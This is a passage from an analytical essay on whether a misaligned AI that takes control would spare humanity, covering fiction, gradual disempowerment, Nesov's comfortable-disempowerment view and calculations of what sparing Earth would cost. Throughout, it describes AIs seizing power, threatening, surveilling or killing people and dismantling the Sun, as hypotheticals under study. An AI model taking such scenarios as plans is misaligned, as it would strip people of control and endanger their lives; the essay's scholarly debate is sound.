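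These writers leave the ending open partly because they care more about the loss of control. In a comment on Nate Soares's essay *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano says he hasn't thought very much about whether an AI would kill everyone, partly because he cares a lot about humanity building a flourishing civilisation, not only about whether people literally die. It would therefore be a mistake to count his stories, or Karnofsky's, as predictions that people survive just because they don't describe deaths.

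### Why an AI might keep survivors

U3 has a practical use for people long before its morality matters. It vaccinates criminal gangs and cult leaders before the attack, or sends them protective suits, and then recruits them to build radios, cameras and vaccines in hidden bases. Anyone who whispers about rebellion disappears by the next morning. U3 also offers governments vaccines and resistant crops in return for surrender, and Russia accepts. Sable, the AI in Yudkowsky and Soares's book, likewise needed people to keep its infrastructure running. Greenblatt also mentions that an AI might kill fewer people to keep human allies for a transitional period.

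This protection ends when machines can do the work, which takes about four years in Clymer's story. Soares compares people to horses, whose numbers fell sharply after the car was invented. Cows have lasted longer, he argues, because nobody can yet take a cow apart and turn the pieces into something more useful. A sufficiently capable AI could do that to a human worker, using the same atoms to build a better trading partner or a drone that doesn't have to be paid.

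A few writers have proposed longer-lasting uses for people. A. Nobody, a pseudonymous essayist, thinks people could realistically survive alongside an AI that pursues a single task only by serving as its caretakers and last line of defence. The idea has some logic, because humans might be able to restart the machines after an accident that disabled all of them at once. But an AI that can design its own industry can also design several unrelated kinds of backup that, unlike humans, would not need farmland or try to retake the planet.

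*An Appeal to AI Superintelligence* relies on uncertainty instead. An AI that sees no use for humanity today may discover one later, and recreating people would then take more resources than preserving them would have. A critic replies that the appeal includes no calculation to support this, and that some of its arguments are valid reasons to keep some humans, but nowhere near the present number. The argument also gets weaker as the AI gets better at biology. If it could grow people from stored genomes at will, it could retain the option of using humans later without keeping anyone alive.

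In *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that curiosity would lead an AI to spare humanity, though even a very powerful AI would have things to learn. They expect a superintelligence to investigate the world without anything like human fascination, just as chess programs win without feeling any drive to win. If it did value interesting things, it could use our matter and energy to build minds it found more interesting than ours.

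Their argument is strongest against an AI that wants the most fascinating minds it can get. An AI might instead be interested in humans because they are the species that built it, and no invented mind could replace them in that role. Carl Shulman, commenting on Soares's essay, also points out that people could have some scientific value, which wouldn't have to be large to justify keeping them, since they would use such a small share of an AI's resources. The bigger difficulty is that this value would run out once the AI finished studying people, which a faster AI would do sooner.

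An AI that wanted to remember humanity forever could do so from records, without keeping anyone alive. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that preserves human brains as if in amber, or saves a file describing how our atoms used to be arranged. It might occasionally run the copies in a controlled setting. Whether its stored scans count as survivors is one of the border cases in defining extinction.

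Records are also enough for an AI that wants something to sell. In what Yudkowsky and Soares call the most plausible story they know in which humanity keeps living, an AI keeps records of the people who once lived and sends probes to every star it can reach. Far away it meets aliens who are defended by their own superintelligence and want to buy a copy of the records. The aliens use it to run digital humans in a zoo. Growing more powerful would not weaken the AI's motive to keep the records, because their value depends on what someone else wants and the AI has to expand a long way before it meets any buyers. The AI would have to keep people alive in the meantime only if the buyers insisted on it.

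A slight wish to preserve people, like U3's, is different because only living people can satisfy it. People still keep horses mostly because they like them, and Soares accepts that an AI that enjoyed having humans around in that way wouldn't kill them. But he thinks giving an AI such a wish is a big unsolved problem. The wish would become easier to satisfy as the AI grew, since the same domes would take up an ever smaller part of what it owned, but the wish itself might change. One commenter on the essay argues that an AI that cares about "something about humans" may keep them alive and well while it is weak, but may stop once it is powerful enough to get exactly what it wants.

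Whether people survive also depends on how easily the AI can keep them from threatening it. Soares thinks that taking people apart would be easier than monitoring them forever to stop them from building a rival AI. Shulman disagrees, estimating that assigning several superintelligent police to every human would take little energy compared with what a human body uses. If he is right, the risk of rebellion gives a dominant AI little reason to kill people, though the survivors would be watched more closely than any human prisoner has been.

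### Survival as bad as death, or worse

Greenblatt notes that survivors could suffer outcomes as bad as death or worse. Someone tortured by an AI would still count as a survivor, so an ending with few deaths could be terrible.

Christiano thinks a fairly weak AI may threaten people to make them back down during a takeover, and may carry out some of the threats. It should lose that motive once people stop resisting. But even then, if a distant civilisation cares what happens to humans, the AI could demand payment for not hurting them, or a third party could pay it to hurt them. Greenblatt thinks this would probably lead to outcomes worse than death, but he finds it unclear why anyone would bother with such a powerless group. Extortion only works on someone who cares about humans and gives in to threats. Anyone who cared that much might also pay the AI to treat people well, which would be safer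 for the AI than extortion.

An AI might also want humans in a form that no human would choose. People feature heavily in an AI's training, so it could end up with preferences about them. Greenblatt thinks this is unlikely to matter much, because an AI that reflected on its goals would probably settle on something less specific than the condition of the humans currently alive. An AI that wanted praise, for example, could get it elsewhere. A commenter on his notes expects that an AI with some leftover goal about humans would nearly always simulate crude ones that say "amazing work" all day. The real people would be dead, much as they are in *AI 2027*, where office creatures replace them. Soares similarly doesn't think an AI spares humanity by building an optimised imitation of it.

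For real people to survive in misery, the AI has to care about them and be wrong about what is good for them. Yudkowsky and Soares give examples on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The AI might grant every wish within an energy limit, until somebody wishes for the end of humanity. It might keep people apart for their own safety and let them ruin their minds with careless wishes. It might satisfy their spite and cruelty as readily as their love, or hold them to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years.

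Yudkowsky and Soares offer these stories as illustrations, not predictions, because they doubt that an AI would care about people at all. They also argue that a very near miss is unlikely. An AI with every human value except a taste for novelty might make people repeat the same "best" day forever. But engineers skilled enough to give an AI all the other values could almost certainly have stopped it from acting before they had added the last one.

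This is a good argument against futures that require both precise engineering and a single mistake. It is weaker against crude leftovers of training, which take no skill to produce. U3's grain of morality is one such leftover, and a fixation on human obedience would be another, so readers who find Clymer's domes believable can't easily dismiss the nastier versions. The domes are more plausible in one respect, because an AI could keep people alive for many reasons, including someone else's wishes, whereas any particular torment needs a particular motive. Greenblatt adds that even if training did leave an AI with strange preferences about people, the result would probably be much less bad than a universe in which an AI tried to maximize suffering.

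## Endings in which people live well but decide nothing

An AI that cares about people but misjudges what is good for them may not make them miserable. In Jack Williamson's story "With Folded Hands" (*Astounding Science Fiction*, July 1947), robots called humanoids keep people safe and take over everything else. Their instructions, displayed on their shop sign, are "To Serve and Obey, And Guard Men from Harm." Underhill, who sells simpler robots in the same small town, sees them appear everywhere within a day. They work for nothing, so they soon replace the police and the bank tellers and put Underhill out of business. Almost anything a person does could lead to an injury, so the humanoids watch everyone closely and constantly intervene. A Kirkus Reviews notice of a later edition describes the result as a ban on anything dangerous, exciting or new.

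People in the story keep their lives and get free help with everything. They lose their work, their privacy and any activity the humanoids consider risky, and they can't choose to die. The humanoids perform brain surgery on anyone who resists, and the patient is happy afterwards. Their inventor, Sledge, built them after one of his discoveries led to a war that destroyed his planet. He designed them so that no human could misuse them, which also means that no human can correct them. Sledge and Underhill try to destroy the humanoids' home planet and fail. After his operation, Sledge remembers nothing of his earlier life and says he is content. Underhill sits with folded hands because there is nothing left to do.

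Under Greenblatt's definition, an operation like Sledge's might count as a death, because it turns the patient into an extremely different person. People can therefore rely on the comfort the humanoids provide only if they never object to it.

In "Friendship is Optimal" (2012), a novella by the pseudonymous writer Iceman, the machine has a kinder instruction. According to the fiction wiki TV Tropes, the toy company Hasbro orders an online game based on *My Little Pony*, and the studio builds an AI version of the character Princess Celestia to run it. The AI, CelestAI, has one drive, which is to satisfy everybody's values "through friendship and ponies", and it needs people's consent. People emigrate to the game by uploading their minds and live there as ponies. CelestAI creates a circle of friends for each of them, who are full people but exist only to suit that one resident.

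The residents keep their minds and get nearly everything they value, as long as it can take the form of ponies. They lose their bodies, the human world and any say in what CelestAI does outside the game. Their consent to uploading also means less than it seems to, because, as TV Tropes points out, CelestAI understands people so well that it could arrange events until almost anyone agreed. Civilisation slowly collapses around those who stay behind, while CelestAI harvests other planets for resources. Iceman wrote the novella as cosmic horror, but some readers took it as wish-fulfilment.

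Both machines' goals centre on people, so people's comfort is secure, but the machines interfere in every part of their lives. Iceman later withdrew the novella as a forecast, arguing that today's language models learn human values from text and work nothing like CelestAI. A misaligned AI built from such models might care only a little about people and mostly about other things.

### A small share, run very well

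Vladimir Nesov thinks people could live well even if AI cared about them only a little. In *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* (2025), Nesov argues that humanity will probably survive in comfort but own almost nothing if companies keep developing AI as they do now and soon build systems that can advance technology without human help.

Nesov's argument requires AIs to care at least slightly about humanity. They might, because they learn from an enormous amount of human writing and developers' attempts to give them good values may partly work. Nesov compares the likely result to how people would feel about a civilisation of intelligent octopuses. Most people wouldn't devote their lives to it, but they also wouldn't let it die out if saving it were completely safe and took almost no effort. Whether training leaves AIs with even this much concern is disputed. The AIs must also be competent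 and coordinated enough to stop their values from drifting, so that their distant descendants still care about humanity.

The next claim is that a superintelligence would have plenty of good designs but a limited supply of matter. It could reuse the best way of running a society as often as it liked, but it couldn't make more matter, and the speed of light and the expansion of the universe would limit how much it could ever collect. An AI that decided to keep people would therefore give them a small allotment of matter or computing power but would have no reason to run it badly. The machinery for running it well would take up only a fraction of the allotment.

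The same machinery could keep people harmless. Nesov suggests that they might have no direct access to the physical world, which would be easy to arrange if they lived as software. Nesov doesn't think this would require changing how they think or making their decisions for them. The laws of physics govern every atom in a person's body without overriding the person's will, and a superintelligence could in principle manage people's surroundings in a similar way. The humanoids rule by constant interference, but a superintelligence could choose not to interfere.

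People would still face a hard limit on growth. The reachable universe contains about four billion galaxies, and on this account the AIs take nearly all of them. A given amount of matter can support only so much computation, so no human mind could grow to match the strongest AIs. In the very distant future, when resources everywhere run down, people's small share would also limit how long they and their civilisation could last. The AIs could fix almost any other hardship with few resources, but to lift this limit they would have to give up a large amount of matter, which they can't replace.

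In the comments, Nesov puts the chance of extinction at 20%, the chance that humanity gets a significant part of the cosmic endowment at perhaps 2%, and the chance of a future that warps humanity against its own considered wishes at about 1%. That leaves roughly 77% for permanent disempowerment in reasonable comfort. These numbers are personal judgements.

Humans have treated weaker species badly, but Nesov argues that their reasons for doing so wouldn't apply to a superintelligence. Farmed animals suffer as a side effect of being useful to people. Endangered species tend to die out because they are hard to preserve. People may not notice the harm they cause, may fail to coordinate, or may not want to put up with the damage the animals do. A superintelligence would have no use for people, so it would have no reason to farm them. It would also notice what it was doing to them, and could protect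 them using few resources and without danger to itself.

The comparison with farming works well, because an AI with no use for humans would lack the most common motive for large-scale cruelty. But it would also lack a motive for keeping people alive. Farmers make sure that cows don't die out, whereas such an AI would keep humans only because it cared about them. The whole argument therefore depends on the AI having some slight regard for humans, and Nesov concedes that the small amount of resources needed to spare humanity "only helps up to a point".

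One commenter calls the outcome a very fragile equilibrium, because AIs that valued people slightly less would use the resources for something else, and AIs that valued them slightly more would share real power. The range of concern that produces this ending is probably wider than the commenter suggests. If a decent allotment is as small as Nesov thinks, the ending could follow from anything between a faint preference and a fairly strong one that still ranked well below the AIs' own projects.

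Another commenter objects, more seriously, that the AI might be impatient. An AI that prefers results sooner could turn the whole biosphere into computing hardware before it had the technology to upload anyone, even if it placed a little value on humanity's long-term survival. A third commenter adds that the AIs' infrastructure would at some point get in people's way, and the AIs would then have to choose to go around them.

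Nesov accepts that the AIs would need to form the intention to preserve humanity while there was still something left to preserve. The option that takes the fewest resources might be to digitise everybody and run or rebuild them later, because rapid industrial expansion on Earth would help the AIs reach distant galaxies before they moved out of reach. An AI could use even fewer resources by skipping the scans and recreating humanity later from genetic data and internet archives, with AIs pretending to be humans to form the new people's first society.

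Nesov admits that this last plan would kill everyone now alive, but says it would preserve "the future of humanity". Under Greenblatt's definition, it would count as extinction. Nesov's 20% may therefore understate the risk to people alive today, since some futures that count as comfortable disempowerment could begin with everyone's death.

A slower transition would help. Nesov suggests that the first AIs to match humans might, like Sable, worry that a more capable successor would have different goals. They might therefore stop anyone from building a superintelligence, perhaps for decades, until they knew how to do it safely. The superintelligences would then also be more likely to inherit whatever regard for people the first AIs had. One commenter sees no reason to expect such caution and thinks AIs would speed up the transition. That may be true of AIs that care little about keeping their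 present values, but an AI with long-term goals would have an obvious reason to worry about its successors.

### Losing control without a coup

People could also end up with a comfortable life and no influence by giving control away. In their account of gradual disempowerment, Kulveit and colleagues start from the dependence of economies, cultures and states on people. These systems respond to votes and purchases, and because they need human work, they also have to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and willing to cooperate. This indirect influence is easy to overlook because people have always had it. If AI does the work, people lose this influence, and their votes and purchases count for less too, even if every AI does what its owner asks.

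In the economy, the process starts with competition between firms, as in Critch's production web. An employer can copy an AI worker as soon as it has the computing power, whereas a human expert takes years to train. Labour law and payroll taxes also make people more expensive to employ. As everyone comes to expect automation, companies and workers invest less in human skills, which leaves people further behind. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise at first and then collapse before AI has taken over every task.

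Wages have made up about 60% of American national output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. Most people can spend only what they earn, so when wages disappear, most people lose their ability to influence what the economy produces.

The result could be mild or severe. In what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people live on investments, redistribution or a basic income and may be richer than ever, but almost all economic activity goes into projects that no human wants or understands. This would be comfortable disempowerment if it became permanent. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer afford necessities, much as in Critch and Tsimerman's story of the solar farms. Anything produced mainly by thinking would stay cheap, so people might struggle to buy food while having access to superb virtual worlds and mood-lifting drugs.

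Culture can currently become only so harmful, because ideas spread from person to person, and an idea that ruins the communities that hold it tends to disappear with them. AIs can already write stories and songs and talk to people all day, and in time they may also be much of the audience. An ideology hostile to humans could then survive without human believers. Kulveit and colleagues see an early, mostly harmless sign of this in "Sydney", the moody and sometimes hostile personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in 2023. So many people wrote about Sydney that it entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting can bring it out in models from other companies.

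Even a flourishing human culture might have little influence. Kulveit and colleagues compare it to many Indigenous cultures in North America, which remain marginal in the countries around them even though their artists have better tools and can reach more people than ever. *Memetic Capture* (2026) treats culture as the start of the spiral, because it gives people the values they use to judge governments and markets. Values that favour AI would lead to weaker regulation and faster adoption, which would change culture further.

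Finally, states need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments extended schooling and political rights partly because they needed skilled workers and motivated armies. Even dictators depend on police who might refuse an order, and have to worry about revolts. A state that taxes AI companies, patrols with drones and runs its offices with software has much less to fear from its citizens. It might still hold elections, but politicians would ask AIs which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law says. Protest would achieve little against a government that could predict and prevent it.

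Countries that live off oil offer a partial preview, since their governments depend less on their citizens' work. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) uses Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as examples and says that most people there live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, where most citizens live fairly comfortably but have little say in government. These two countries illustrate comfortable disempowerment better than they illustrate ruin. However, their rulers still have to keep human soldiers and officials happy, and the rulers of a fully automated state would not.

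Kulveit and colleagues argue that the three systems can't be relied on to keep one another in check, because using one to repair another often just moves the problem. If the state pays everyone an income from AI profits, for example, people no longer need wages, but the state gains power over them just as it stops needing them. If the state protects people from manipulative AI culture, it also gains control over what they see. Giving voters more direct power would put more weight on their opinions, which AI culture shapes.

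By the time people want to reverse all this, it may be too painful to do. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that an organisation can keep the legal authority and the physical means to switch off a system but have no workable way to operate without it. It recommends independent backup systems, retained human expertise and rehearsed procedures for going back. These cost money, so firms under competitive pressure would be tempted to cut them.

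### Whether loyal advisers would prevent it

The philosopher Petr Jedlička argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that scenarios of gradual decline include feedback that makes things worse but leave out feedback that would slow the decline. They show a society heading for disaster "without meaningful opposition". Jedlička expects that people would argue about what AI meant for them, organise, and perhaps fight, long before they had lost all their power. This is a good reason to doubt that the decline would be smooth, but it doesn't show that the resistance would win. A violent conflict could also push governments to automate their armies sooner.

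In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson objects that even if humans earn no wages, some will still own companies, land and computers, and AIs can invest the proceeds for them. If AIs earn no wages, all income goes to these owners. If AIs earn wages, competition from ever more copies may drive their pay down to the cost of running them, and governments can tax anything above that. Davidson concludes that power would become concentrated among a few humans, not that all humans would lose it.

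Davidson imagines the dozens of people who lead the dominant countries and AI companies. If developers have solved alignment, each leader can ask a truthful superintelligent assistant whether current policy will leave them disempowered. The leaders are few enough to negotiate, and they deal with one another repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier. At worst, they could wait in a bunker while their AIs competed, then take control of what the AIs had gained. Davidson guesses that total disempowerment despite solved alignment is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

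Giving each person a loyal AI representative could extend this protection to everybody. Jan Kulveit replies in *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement* that companies and states would have better ones. A person who sues a large company today faces a better legal team, but can sometimes outsmart it because its members are human too. If both sides rely on AI, the company can pay for more thinking. Its AIs can also share information and work towards one goal, while millions of personal AIs serve people who want different things. Kulveit still expects personal AIs to help a little, but thinks people would also need a state designed to protect their influence. He admits that nobody has a good theory of how AIs of unequal strength would bargain.

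This answers the proposal to give everyone a representative better than it answers Davidson, in whose scenario leaders would have the strongest AIs. Defenders of the gradual disempowerment argument reply that leaders have less control than they appear to, because they mostly serve the institutions they head. British officials still collect taxes in the king's name, though the king has almost no say in how much they collect or how it is spent. An AI loyal to the institution could make a president a similar figurehead. A critic of this comparison points out that English kings noticed they were losing power, and that Charles I fought a civil war over it and was executed.

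One of the original paper's authors says the disagreement depends on whether collective action problems become easier or harder as everyone gets smarter together. AI advisers might find compromises that humans would miss, or they might find cleverer ways to threaten one another. The author imagines monkeys whose forest lies next to a human city. Some humans loyally represent the monkeys and invest money for them, but other people keep bidding for the land and earn more than the representatives can. Eventually the monkeys have to sell the forest, and then they go broke paying rent.

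Davidson also tries to construct the most convincing version of the threat, and finds it more convincing than he expected. In it, hundreds of companies sell AI products, and AIs sometimes pursue worthless projects of their own. Many users come to think this is fine, because the belief justifies a way of life that benefits them. Everyone could ask for good advice, but most people prefer not to hear it. They choose AIs that play down the long-term danger, and they treat warnings as attacks on their status. A minority keeps using truthful AIs and investing carefully, but it launches fewer AI companies and its share of the world shrinks.

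As Davidson says, the story relies on AIs being somewhat misaligned. Without that assumption, his objection seems strong, and a small group of humans would more likely keep control. That would not be permanent disempowerment of humanity, but it might look much the same to nearly everyone outside the group, because they would depend on its goodwill for everything they had.

### How long the comfort could last

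David Duvenaud, another of the paper's authors, told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that people in an economy run by machines would go from essential producers to "meddlesome parasites". In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, agrees with most of the gradual disempowerment argument but thinks it is too cautious. He says humans probably wouldn't survive the process for long.

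Mowshowitz puts less weight on taxes than Kulveit and colleagues do, because he thinks ordinary people have little effective influence even now. He thinks they are protected because those in power need them to be there and do the work, and because they can strike or rebel. AI removes both protections. Most people would then be unable to produce anything worth the resources needed to keep them alive. Owners who let their AIs act freely would outcompete owners who interfered, so more and more AIs would end up under nobody's control. Mowshowitz expects people to lose control first, then their resources, and then their lives. This doesn't require any AI to disobey an instruction or plot against humanity.

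After permanently losing control to AI, people might still live well for a decade or more before extinction. Mowshowitz distinguishes the moment when everyone dies from the earlier moment when humanity no longer has a realistic way out. He quotes the researcher davidad, who expected an irreversible loss of control within one to five years but extinction only after ten to twenty, because robotics is difficult, and he finds this plausible. In the years between, people could not judge from their comfort whether it would last.

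Nesov agrees that people would have no leverage, but thinks they wouldn't need any. He thinks the AIs' own preference, however slight, would keep people comfortable even though they were useless. A commenter on Kulveit's essay similarly compares people to pets, which depend entirely on their owners and are often treated well, but adds that nearly all the AIs would have to value people for their own sake.

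Nesov and Mowshowitz both think that matter and energy will be scarce. Nesov uses this to explain why people's share would be small, but Mowshowitz thinks it gives every competitor a reason to take that share. Nesov's conclusion follows only if something protects the share from any AI that wants it. A single dominant AI could protect it, and so could a group of AIs that kept its agreements. *AGI and Lock-in* describes methods for preserving a regime's purpose, and these could also preserve a promise to leave people alone. AIs in open competition would struggle to keep such a promise, for the same reason as the companies in Critch's production web.

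Timing explains part of the disagreement. Nesov places the remaining danger in the transitional period, before AIs have an overwhelming advantage, which is largely the period Mowshowitz describes. People might face a few dangerous decades and then, if they survived, an extremely long and stable retirement.

How well the AIs coordinate could therefore matter more than how much each one cares about people. Mowshowitz's AIs may be loyal to their individual users, at least at first, which is far more than Nesov's scenario requires. If Mowshowitz is right about competition, this loyalty won't save the users. But if all the powerful AIs shared and enforced even a slight regard for people, they could keep people comfortable for as long as the resources lasted.

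## What sparing humanity would cost, and why a low cost does not settle the matter

An AI's slight regard for people could keep them alive only if it outweighed what the AI had to give up for them. The AI would lose some sunlight it could have collected, and some time, because it could not build at full speed while keeping the air breathable. Both losses are tiny shares of what the AI could eventually own. Their small size, which some people find reassuring, helps only if the AI is willing to give up something for humanity.

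### The Earth's share of the sunlight

An AI that wanted as much energy as possible would probably build a Dyson swarm. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) describes how to make one from Mercury. Machines start with one square kilometre of solar panels on the planet's surface and use the power to mine rock and launch it into space. They turn half of Mercury's mass into thin mirrors, which supply power for more mining. Even if each batch of rock takes five years to become working collectors, Mercury is gone after 31 years. Most of it is used in the last four, so people on Earth would notice little change in daylight for decades and then lose it quickly.

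The finished mirrors have the same total area as a sphere around the Sun at Mercury's distance, well inside the Earth's orbit. Waste heat from the swarm might keep the Earth fairly warm, but crops can't grow on infrared light. People who lived off the land would therefore need a gap in the swarm to let sunlight through.

The light that the AI would give up is easy to calculate. The Earth catches whatever hits its disc, which has an area of π*R*², where *R* is the planet's radius, about 6.4 × 10⁶ metres. By the time sunlight gets this far, it has spread over a sphere of area 4π*d*², where *d* is the distance to the Sun, about 1.5 × 10¹¹ metres. The Earth's share is one area divided by the other:

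π*R*² / 4π*d*² = (*R* / 2*d*)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

That is about one part in 2.2 billion. The Sun gives off 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, so the Earth receives about 1.7 × 10¹⁷.

This figure describes the small patch of the swarm directly between the Sun and the Earth at one moment. As the Earth orbits, the patch sweeps out a thin band all the way round the Sun over a year. If the collectors form a fixed ring and can't move out of the way, the whole band has to stay empty all year. Seen from the Sun, the band extends by an angle of *R*/*d* above and below the plane of the Earth's orbit, so it covers a share *R*/*d* of the sphere, or about 4 × 10⁻⁵. This is about 100,000 times the area of the patch. Nearly all of the extra light misses the Earth, because the planet is behind only one small part of the band at any moment.

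Both calculations treat the Sun as a point, but it is about a hundred times as wide as the Earth, so keeping its whole disc in view takes a wider gap. A fixed band at Mercury's distance would have to grow to roughly 0.7% of the sphere. An AI could avoid most of this waste by tilting collectors as the Earth passed behind them, or by catching the stray light with other collectors farther out. The only unavoidable loss is the light that lands on the Earth.

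People themselves need far less than that. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky points out that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so 800 gigawatts would power all of humanity. That is about one part in 200,000 of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Growing the food would take perhaps a hundred times as much light, since crops store only around 1% of what falls on them, but that is still less than a thousandth of the total.

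### The cost of waiting

Losing time would set back an AI that wants to expand across the universe much more than losing light would, because galaxies keep passing beyond the event horizon, the boundary past which they can't be reached. According to the *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025), most of the galaxies in pictures such as the Hubble Deep Field have already crossed it. Telescopes still pick up light these galaxies emitted long ago, but a signal sent to them today would never arrive.

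Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, puts the boundary of the reachable universe 16.5 billion light years away and calculates that it moves inwards by about one light year each year, measured against the present spacing of the galaxies. Volume depends on the cube of the radius, so the reachable volume shrinks by about three parts in 16.5 billion each year. Ord rounds this to one part in five billion, the figure he also gives in *The Precipice*.

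The length of the delay is more of a guess. In a comment on Soares's essay *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano says that keeping the Earth liveable would slow an AI down by more like a month than a year. In his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt guesses that the delay would be under a month and thinks it would very likely be under a year. At Ord's rate, the AI would lose one part in five billion (2 × 10⁻¹⁰) of everything it could reach if it were delayed by a year, and one part in 60 billion (about 1.7 × 10⁻¹¹) if it were delayed by a month.

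Sparing humanity would delay an AI's expansion because industry growing at full speed on Earth would wreck the climate. Christiano considers this a much more important danger to people than a Dyson swarm. Nearly all the power that machines use ends up as heat, and if that heat came to 1% of the sunlight reaching the Earth, the planet would warm by about one degree. Ord puts humanity's current power use at about 12 trillion watts, so industry could grow a little over a hundredfold before reaching that point. Around then, an AI that wanted to keep the Earth liveable would have to move most of its growth into space, with less equipment than it could have built by continuing to grow on Earth.

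The time lost would depend on how fast the AI's industry doubled. Suppose, for illustration, that ruining the Earth first would let the AI start in space with a thousand times as much equipment, a head start of about ten doublings. That would save the AI a month if its industry doubled every three days, or ten months if it doubled every month. Armstrong and Sandberg's swarm grows much more slowly. Its area increases by a factor of about 4 × 10¹⁶ in 31 years, or one doubling roughly every seven months, so ten doublings would take nearly six years. Even a six-year delay would lose the AI only about a billionth of the reachable universe.

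An AI that grows faster therefore gives up less by sparing people. Christiano says that on MIRI's views, which he finds implausible, the delay from sparing them should be hours or days. The writers who expect the most sudden takeover are also among those most convinced that everyone would die, so their pessimism can't rest on how much the AI would give up.

Ord's rate depends on the standard model of cosmology, in which the expansion of space keeps accelerating. He notes that some evidence casts doubt on the model. If the acceleration stopped, galaxies might not pass permanently out of reach, and an AI could lose even less by delaying.

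On the same scale, the sunlight hardly matters. Ord estimates that there are between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars within reach, so an AI that left humanity the entire Sun forever would lose one of them. The sunlight would matter more at the beginning, if the AI needed it to launch spacecraft. But Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that sending very low-mass probes to every reachable galaxy would take at most about six hours of the Sun's output. Leaving open a band that lets through 4 × 10⁻⁵ of the sunlight would add about one second.

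### Cheaper and dearer ways to keep people

Greenblatt ranks the ways of sparing humanity by how much of an AI's long-run resources each would require. Ord's rate converts these estimates into delays.

| What the AI preserves | Share of its resources | Delay with the same cost |
|---|---|---|
| The Earth, without catastrophic damage | Probably under a billionth | Under five years |
| People in shelters on a ruined Earth | Less than for an intact Earth | Shorter |
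| People only as uploads | Perhaps a trillionth, possibly less | Under two days |

Shelters take fewer resources than an intact Earth because the AI only has to supply the people inside with air, food and cooling. Uploads take even fewer because they need no farmland or air, and the AI can pause them while it builds. Once a swarm is running, the difference between shelters and uploads is small in absolute terms, because even the bodies of eight billion people use only about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ of the Sun's power. The AI saves resources mostly by not having to build around people at the start.

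The options that take fewer resources are also worse for people. Many would object to being uploaded, and under Greenblatt's definition that objection could make uploading count as death. An AI that only wanted humanity to continue in some form would have no reason to leave Earth intact, which takes the most resources. It would do so only if it also cared about the planet or about what people want for themselves.

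### The same prices in galaxies

A billionth of the reachable universe is still an enormous amount. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that probes travelling at 99% of the speed of light could reach about four billion galaxies, so a billionth would be about four galaxies. Ord counts about 20 billion because he includes fainter galaxies and extends the limit to the farthest distance light could reach. On his figures, each year of delay puts three galaxies out of reach, or thousands of stars every second.

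A month's delay would therefore lose about a quarter of a galaxy. If a typical galaxy has 100 billion stars, that is 25 billion stars, or roughly three for every person alive. An AI that cared about the fraction of its wealth it lost might find one part in 60 billion too small to worry about, but one that cared about absolute amounts would be choosing between one human and three stars, with everything it could build from them. The comparison an AI would make depends on the form of its values, which we can't learn from astronomy.

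For an agent that cares about the very long run, though, even large delays can be worth accepting. Bostrom (2003) argued that, from a utilitarian point of view, cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. Ord's later figures would justify an even longer delay, since he finds that it takes about 50 million years to lose 1% of the reachable volume. He adds that waiting a year would be worthwhile if it made spacecraft faster by one part in five billion, or made the project that much more likely to succeed.

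An AI planning its own expansion could reason in the same way. It might well spend more than a month testing its probes, and some of the delay from sparing people could overlap with that testing. But the same reasoning can also count against sparing them. If their survival made the AI's plans even one part in 60 billion more likely to fail, that risk would outweigh a month's delay. Because the delay matters so little, almost any other consideration could decide whether the AI spares people.

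### Why an indifferent AI would not pay

In *The Sun is big*, Yudkowsky disputes the claim that superintelligences will leave the Earth alone because the solar system is so large. He attributes this claim to accelerationists, who want AI development to go faster. He compares the Sun's output to the fortune of Bernard Arnault, the luxury-goods billionaire, who has about $170 billion. On that scale, the Earth's sunlight is worth $77.18. Arnault could give a stranger that much without noticing, but the stranger shouldn't count on it.

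The comparison is narrower than it may look. Yudkowsky isn't saying that Arnault never does any good with his money. If Arnault wanted something that cost $77, he would buy it, but so would many people who are far less rich. What matters is whether he wants it. Even if he handed out $77 at random until he had nothing left, he could do it only about two billion times. There are many more possible things to spend $77 on than that, so any particular one would probably get nothing. (Yudkowsky also denies that humanity could buy the sunlight through trade.)

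In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares answers a similar hope, that an AI would ignore the little energy on Earth and go off to mine asteroids, by pointing out that it can take Earth's energy too. For an indifferent AI, the only question would be whether the biosphere contains more energy than it takes to extract, and living things are full of energy, which is why animals eat them.

He recalls that burning a square metre of biosphere yields about ten times as much energy as a day of sunlight on the same area, though he hasn't checked the figure for years. Even if that were true of the whole planet, the total would equal less than half a millisecond of the Sun's output. The energy would be useful mainly before the AI had a swarm. Soares suggests that extra energy at that stage could speed up the AI's thinking or its probes, allowing it to reach some extra galaxies. Christiano calls this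 a rounding error compared with what the AI would lose by slowing down industry. That seems right, because the swarm would soon make the energy from the biosphere irrelevant.

But Soares's argument doesn't depend on the biosphere being worth burning. If the AI wraps the Sun in collectors or takes it apart, life on Earth ends even if the AI never touches the Earth. An indifferent AI could do this without gaining anything from people's deaths, because the plan that best suits its other goals will leave the Earth enough sunlight only by coincidence.

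### Whether an AI would want all the sunlight

The argument requires an AI that keeps finding uses for more energy. Yudkowsky acknowledges this and asks why superintelligences wouldn't each use a few gigawatts and stop there. His simplest answer is that if a company's AI escaped into the woods with one solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would call it a failure and build another. Companies want AIs that can cure cancer, and he doubts that an easygoing AI could.

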